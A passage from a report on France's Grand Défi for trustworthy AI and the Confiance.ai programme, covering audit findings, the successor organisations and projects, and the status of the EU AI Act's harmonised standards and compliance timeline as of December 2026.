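It is much less clear what PRISSMA delivered. The Cour des comptes's 2025 audit lists the project among those the Grand Défi funded, but names no output or vehicle approval from it. The audit also lists the EU-backed AI testing facilities in which France won a part. These cover health, farming and food, smart cities, manufacturing and edge computing, but none is specifically for autonomous mobility, so the list provides no evidence that the third objective succeeded.

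### What the auditors found

The Cour des comptes examined the whole national AI strategy and does not give separate budget figures for this Grand Défi. For the economic strand of the first phase (2018–2022), the state programmed €390 million and committed €114 million, or 29%. This strand included the grand challenges on AI and a separate scheme called "Challenges IA", and the shortfall could lie in any part of the strand. If the state put about €30 million into the trustworthy AI challenge, that would be roughly a quarter of the amount committed.

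Even these totals are approximate. The administrations in charge had not kept a rigorous record of what the state programmed, committed and spent, and they had great difficulty reconstructing it for the auditors. The Cour could not establish a reliable figure for private funding of the first phase, which makes it hard to check how much the companies contributed to Confiance.ai's €45 million.

The auditors criticised the management of the two grand challenges. Momentum faded when their coordinators left, and the tracking of money and results became patchy. The auditors called the medical challenge's record mixed. They gave no overall verdict on the trustworthy AI challenge but described what it had funded, including the programme's first white paper and more than a hundred software components at various levels of maturity.

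That is well above the 60 or so components that SystemX reported in 2024, and the 50 tools that the Association later counted alongside more than 130 guidelines. The auditors may have counted some documents as software. The number of components online measures output, and the audit has no figures on how many companies use them.

The economy ministry's enterprise directorate found that the organisations sponsoring Challenges IA adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. The Cour linked this to the lack of any rigorous evaluation of how robust the solutions were for a given use. Confiance.ai was meant to fill this gap. The finding is good evidence that industry needed a method for evaluating robustness, though not that the programme's method works.

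The Cour judged the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, more favourably and described that phase's progress on trustworthy AI as "real". But its examples were mostly the European testing facilities and INESIA, a new national institute for AI evaluation and security, so we can learn little about the Grand Défi from this praise.

*L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report of April 2026 (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), largely summarised the Cour's findings on the strategy and was not a second audit. The senators added that France had no national AI coordinator between July 2025 and March 2026, which they found surprising for a national priority. The grand challenges had suffered similarly when their coordinators left.

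### The Association, Quebec and CSIA

By March 2024 the partners were planning what to do after the funding ended. They wanted to maintain the tools, expand their use in industry, and start new research on the types of AI that Confiance.ai had left out.

The European Trustworthy AI Association took on the maintenance. Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and SystemX led a one-year trial period with support from France 2030 and produced about 30 open-source releases. The Association was legally established in Brussels in September 2025. By November, more than 30 organisations had joined, including research laboratories in eight countries. The Association offers companies training and expert support, and its members share the costs.

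For 2026, the Association planned to recruit more members, add their tools to the collection and contribute to standards. The few public signs of activity that year are consistent. The Association has a b2match profile for a 2026 business matchmaking event, and in June SystemX wrote that the Association was maintaining the method and components. The releases are better evidence of maintenance than either of these, though they predate the legal founding.

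The programme also left behind a specialised master's degree in trustworthy AI, which SystemX runs with the engineering school CentraleSupélec. The first twelve students started in September 2024.

Cooperation with Quebec started before Confiance.ai. Thales had contributed since 2018 to DEEL, a project in which French and Quebec researchers worked on dependable and explainable machine learning. In 2024 Confiance.ai signed a memorandum of understanding with Confiance IA, a Quebec programme in which companies from different industries develop methods and tools together. The two programmes had already collaborated for over a year, and SystemX thought they would probably share use cases, methods and tools. It reported no joint product or trial result at that point.

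In *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), SystemX announced CSIA (short for "trust in AI systems" in French), a 48-month project to carry out the new research. CSIA covers generative AI and hybrid AI, such as neural networks combined with physical models. It aims to extend the Association's method and tools to these systems and to adapt them to the requirements of the EU AI Act.

The partners plan about ten industrial use cases, including a chatbot that answers questions about past flights and a system that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures. Another proposes routes for ships using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The air traffic case is closer to the original idea of a critical system than counting gas bottles was, so a published result for it, with a baseline, would be more informative than anything from the 2024 trials.

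CSIA started with nine partners: Naval Group, Octopize, Safenai, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and SystemX. They include four of the nine companies that founded Confiance.ai, but not Renault or Air Liquide. The project is still open to new members.

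## Standards, certification and the EU AI Act

Engineers can measure how much accuracy a detector loses in poor light, but a certifier also needs a rule for how much loss is acceptable. The French state wanted the Grand Défi's standards work to help supply such rules. The European Commission proposed a law on AI, now called the AI Act, on 21 April 2021, and France gave AFNOR its mandate a month later. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems on subjects such as robustness and human oversight, and most of the technical detail has to come from European standards.

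### How a standard gains legal effect

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested. It goes through five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on named subjects. It did this for the AI Act in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.
2. Experts write the drafts in JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee on AI. They can also adopt international standards.
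3. National standards bodies such as AFNOR comment and vote on each draft in an "enquiry". A second vote, the Formal Vote, normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then checks that it reflects the law and, if it does, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
5. Companies that follow the cited standard get a *presumption of conformity* with the legal requirements it covers.

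If a company builds a medical scanner to a cited standard on robustness, the authorities presume that the scanner meets the Act's robustness requirement. Standards are voluntary, so a competitor may ignore this one, but it must then show by other means that its scanner complies. The standard would not help either company show that it meets the Act's separate requirement on human oversight.

CEN and CENELEC shortened the third step in October 2025. If the enquiry goes well, they skip the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments only in the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. It saves time, but a small company that spots an unworkable requirement during the enquiry may have to wait until the revision to have it changed.

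Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* lists the ten subjects of the 2023 request. The table below matches them, by title only, to projects listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject requested | Closest project | Latest recorded step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | enquiry draft, May 2026 |
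| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | in development |
| Record keeping | prEN 18229-1 | sent to enquiry, 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency and information for users | prEN 18229-2 | in development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | in development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (images), ISO/IEC 23282 (language) | in development |
| Robustness | none with the word in its title | none |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | in development |
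| Quality management | EN 18286 | cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | in development |

The two enquiry dates come from CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*. Digital Policy Alert gives the citation date for EN 18286, the only one of these standards that the Commission had cited as of late October 2026.

The gap on robustness is surprising because Confiance.ai's researchers described their robustness tests in more detail than any others. Portail Qualité lists only major projects, about half of the 35 that JTC 21 was developing, so a less prominent project may cover robustness. JTC 21 could also adopt parts of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks.

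### Who checks a high-risk system

The EU AI Act is less strict than Hub France IA suggested when it wrote that every high-risk system would need an examination by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

The Act defines high-risk systems through two annexes. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and biometric identification. Of these, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The maker of a recruitment tool does its own assessment.

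Section A of Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. For products covered by these laws, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which may or may not involve a notified body. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only by also applying harmonised standards, or "common specifications" from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. Applying EN 18286 is not enough, because it covers quality management, which is a duty of the company and not one of those technical requirements.

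Section B covers aircraft, road vehicles, trains and marine equipment, and the 2026 amendment added machinery. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products, so the EU has to add matching requirements to each industry's own rules. Many of Confiance.ai's founding companies work in these industries. Aviation law governs Airbus's aircraft and Safran's engines, and vehicle law governs Renault's cars and Valeo's car parts. JTC 21's standards will probably affect these companies' main products only indirectly.

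### AFNOR's mandate and roadmap

In May 2021 the state asked AFNOR to create a trusted set of standards to go with the tools and processes for certifying critical AI systems. AFNOR's regional delegate Fauroux quotes the mandate in *IA* (2025). The plan was also meant to increase France's influence. Hub France IA's list of AFNOR's tasks includes promoting "standards of interest to France" and involving smaller companies and researchers in the work.

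About 260 French participants took part in AFNOR's consultation in the summer of 2021. The resulting roadmap probably dates from March 2022. Hub France IA gives March 2021, which is too early because AFNOR had neither the mandate nor the responses by then. ActuIA's page for Patrick Bezombes, chairman of the French AI standards committee, dates the article announcing the roadmap to 25 April 2022.

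The roadmap has six axes, which ActuIA describes in some detail:

1. trust, with priority for security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness, each with a definition, technical requirements and metrics;
2. governance and management, including risk management;
3. human supervision and the reporting of incidents, so that a person can take over when a system leaves its normal operating range;
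4. the skills of certification bodies;
5. digital tools, mainly simulation and synthetic data;
6. easier access to standards, through a consultation platform.

The fifth axis addresses Chiaroni's concern about who qualifies a simulator. The first three axes overlap heavily with the Commission's ten subjects, but this is weak evidence of French influence because the Commission had proposed its law before AFNOR began the consultation. AFNOR could see from the proposal what the EU would need.

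In the roadmap, AFNOR thought that two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and ISO/IEC 23894 on its risks, might become harmonised European standards, but so far they have not. JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286 for quality management and is drafting prEN 18228 for risk management.

ActuIA also wrote that the Grand Défi had "served as the technical framework" for the Commission's April 2021 proposal. This seems unlikely, because Confiance.ai was less than four months old at the time and AFNOR had no mandate. The claim makes more sense as an ambition to supply the technical framework for the law once it applied, and the rest of this section treats it that way.

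### What the French contributed to the European drafts

Hub France IA gives two examples of European work whose drafting France was influencing: the characteristics of trustworthy AI and a catalogue of risks. It gives no project numbers, so the matches here are based on titles.

The first is probably prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". By July 2026 it had three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Of these, only transparency is among the six characteristics in AFNOR's first axis, although human oversight is in the third axis. The logging part had reached the enquiry stage, and all three were still drafts in the autumn.

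The risk catalogue is probably a planned technical report called "AI Risks – Check List for AI Risks Management", which had no number in July 2026. Technical reports provide information rather than requirements, so this one is unlikely to bring a presumption of conformity even when finished.

The evidence of Grand Défi support for both projects is indirect. The state paid AFNOR to organise French participation, and Hub France IA presents the European work as part of that effort, so public money probably helped French experts take part. The evidence doesn't show which passages they wrote or whether they used results from Confiance.ai.

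The link is weaker still for language processing. Aufrant (2023), of Inria, the French computer science institute, reported in *CEN-CENELEC JTC 21* that the committee's experts had begun an inventory of language-processing tasks and were starting a standard for measuring performance. The standard appears to be ISO/IEC 23282, which was still in development at the international level in July 2026. Inria was a founding partner of Confiance.ai, but Aufrant mentions neither the programme nor Grand Défi funding.

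The clearest documented contact between Confiance.ai and the standards bodies is a conference on 10 March 2022, during France's presidency of the EU Council. AFNOR, Confiance.ai and the data and AI association BDVA hosted it together, and the director general of CEN and CENELEC moderated a round table (CEN-CENELEC, 2022). The conference shows that the programme had access to the standards bodies, but not that it changed any draft standard.

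In the abstract of the second edition of *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, the partners claimed that the programme both followed the coming European rules and contributed to them "in support of standards". They named no standard, so the claim is too general to check. EN 18286, the only standard with legal effect so far, had a German convenor, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, so it is not an obvious French success, though French experts may have contributed.

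### Labels and process certificates

Companies can also seek certificates and labels that the Act does not require. In 2022 Confiance.ai agreed with VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, to work on a joint label. It is unclear what became of the label. It might have reassured buyers, but it would not by itself have given a presumption of conformity with the Act.

LNE, the national metrology laboratory, certifies the processes by which companies develop AI. It joined Confiance.ai in 2021, but it is unclear whether the Grand Défi paid for the certification scheme. AFNOR promotes a similar certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. Both certificates can show a buyer that a company works in an orderly way, but not that a particular AI system, such as a pedestrian detector, is robust.

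### Who needs the standards and who writes them

AFNOR and Hub France IA held nine online sessions between October 2022 and April 2023, with support from the start-up association France Digitale. They counted 251 attendances, an average of 28 per session, presumably including some people who came more than once.

The organisers judged users' knowledge of regulation insufficient and their knowledge of standards "nil". They did not find this alarming, since users come at the end of the chain and do not design the systems. It does matter to anyone hoping buyers will ask for certified products. The organisers based these ratings on discussion, not a survey. Many participants came because they were already interested, so awareness among French companies in general was probably lower.

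Suppliers knew more, especially about bias, but they feared "colossal" effects on their business. They expected to need standards to prove compliance, and worried about paying first for the standards documents and then for the changes needed to meet them, which they thought small firms could hardly afford. Most of these discussions took place before the European Parliament had settled its position on the Act, so participants were reacting to an unfinished law. The 2026 amendment partly addresses the concern about cost by allowing smaller companies simpler technical documentation and, in many cases, a simpler quality management system.

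François Terrier, a programme director at CEA-List, made the opposite case in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), arguing that nobody can certify any level of safety without regulation and standards. Engineers generally cannot trace a neural network's settings back to requirements, so an assessor needs some other agreed basis for judging it.

Terrier's institute was a founding partner of Confiance.ai and sends experts to the standards committees, so he was not a neutral observer. His argument is still convincing for critical systems, but he also wrote that engineering dependable AI was "still in its infancy". This weakens his position, because a committee writing standards for immature methods has to choose between vague requirements and precise ones that may soon be out of date, and either would hurt suppliers.

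The committee's membership also matters. Very few start-ups had taken part in standards bodies before France Digitale's partnership with AFNOR, ActuIA reported. Responding to the impression that standards are for large groups, Bezombes said that start-ups and small firms were essential and had to make their voices heard. JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 lasted four days and drew around 200 registrations, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025). A large company can pay for an engineer's time at such meetings much more easily than a ten-person firm can.

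Companies do not write the standards alone. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and CEN and CENELEC say that the enquiry is open to all stakeholders. The criticism has continued, however. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Her request does not establish that large companies have dominated JTC 21, but outsiders will find it hard to tell without more transparency.

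### Where the rules stand in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and then a second one in August 2025. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules themselves:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

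Parliament and the Council gave the late standards as one reason, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, therefore, no company has to meet the Act's robustness requirement. Many existing products will be exempt for longer, because a company that has put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design.

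Neither the Grand Défi nor anyone else has yet given the Act a technical framework. There is still time to contribute, since most of the drafts are unfinished and the amended Act requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of product laws. But Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, about twenty months before the drafts on risk management and logging went to enquiry, so the work is now up to AFNOR's experts, the former partners and the European Trustworthy AI Association. Their best opportunity may be robustness, where Confiance.ai has a written test procedure and JTC 21 has no prominent draft.
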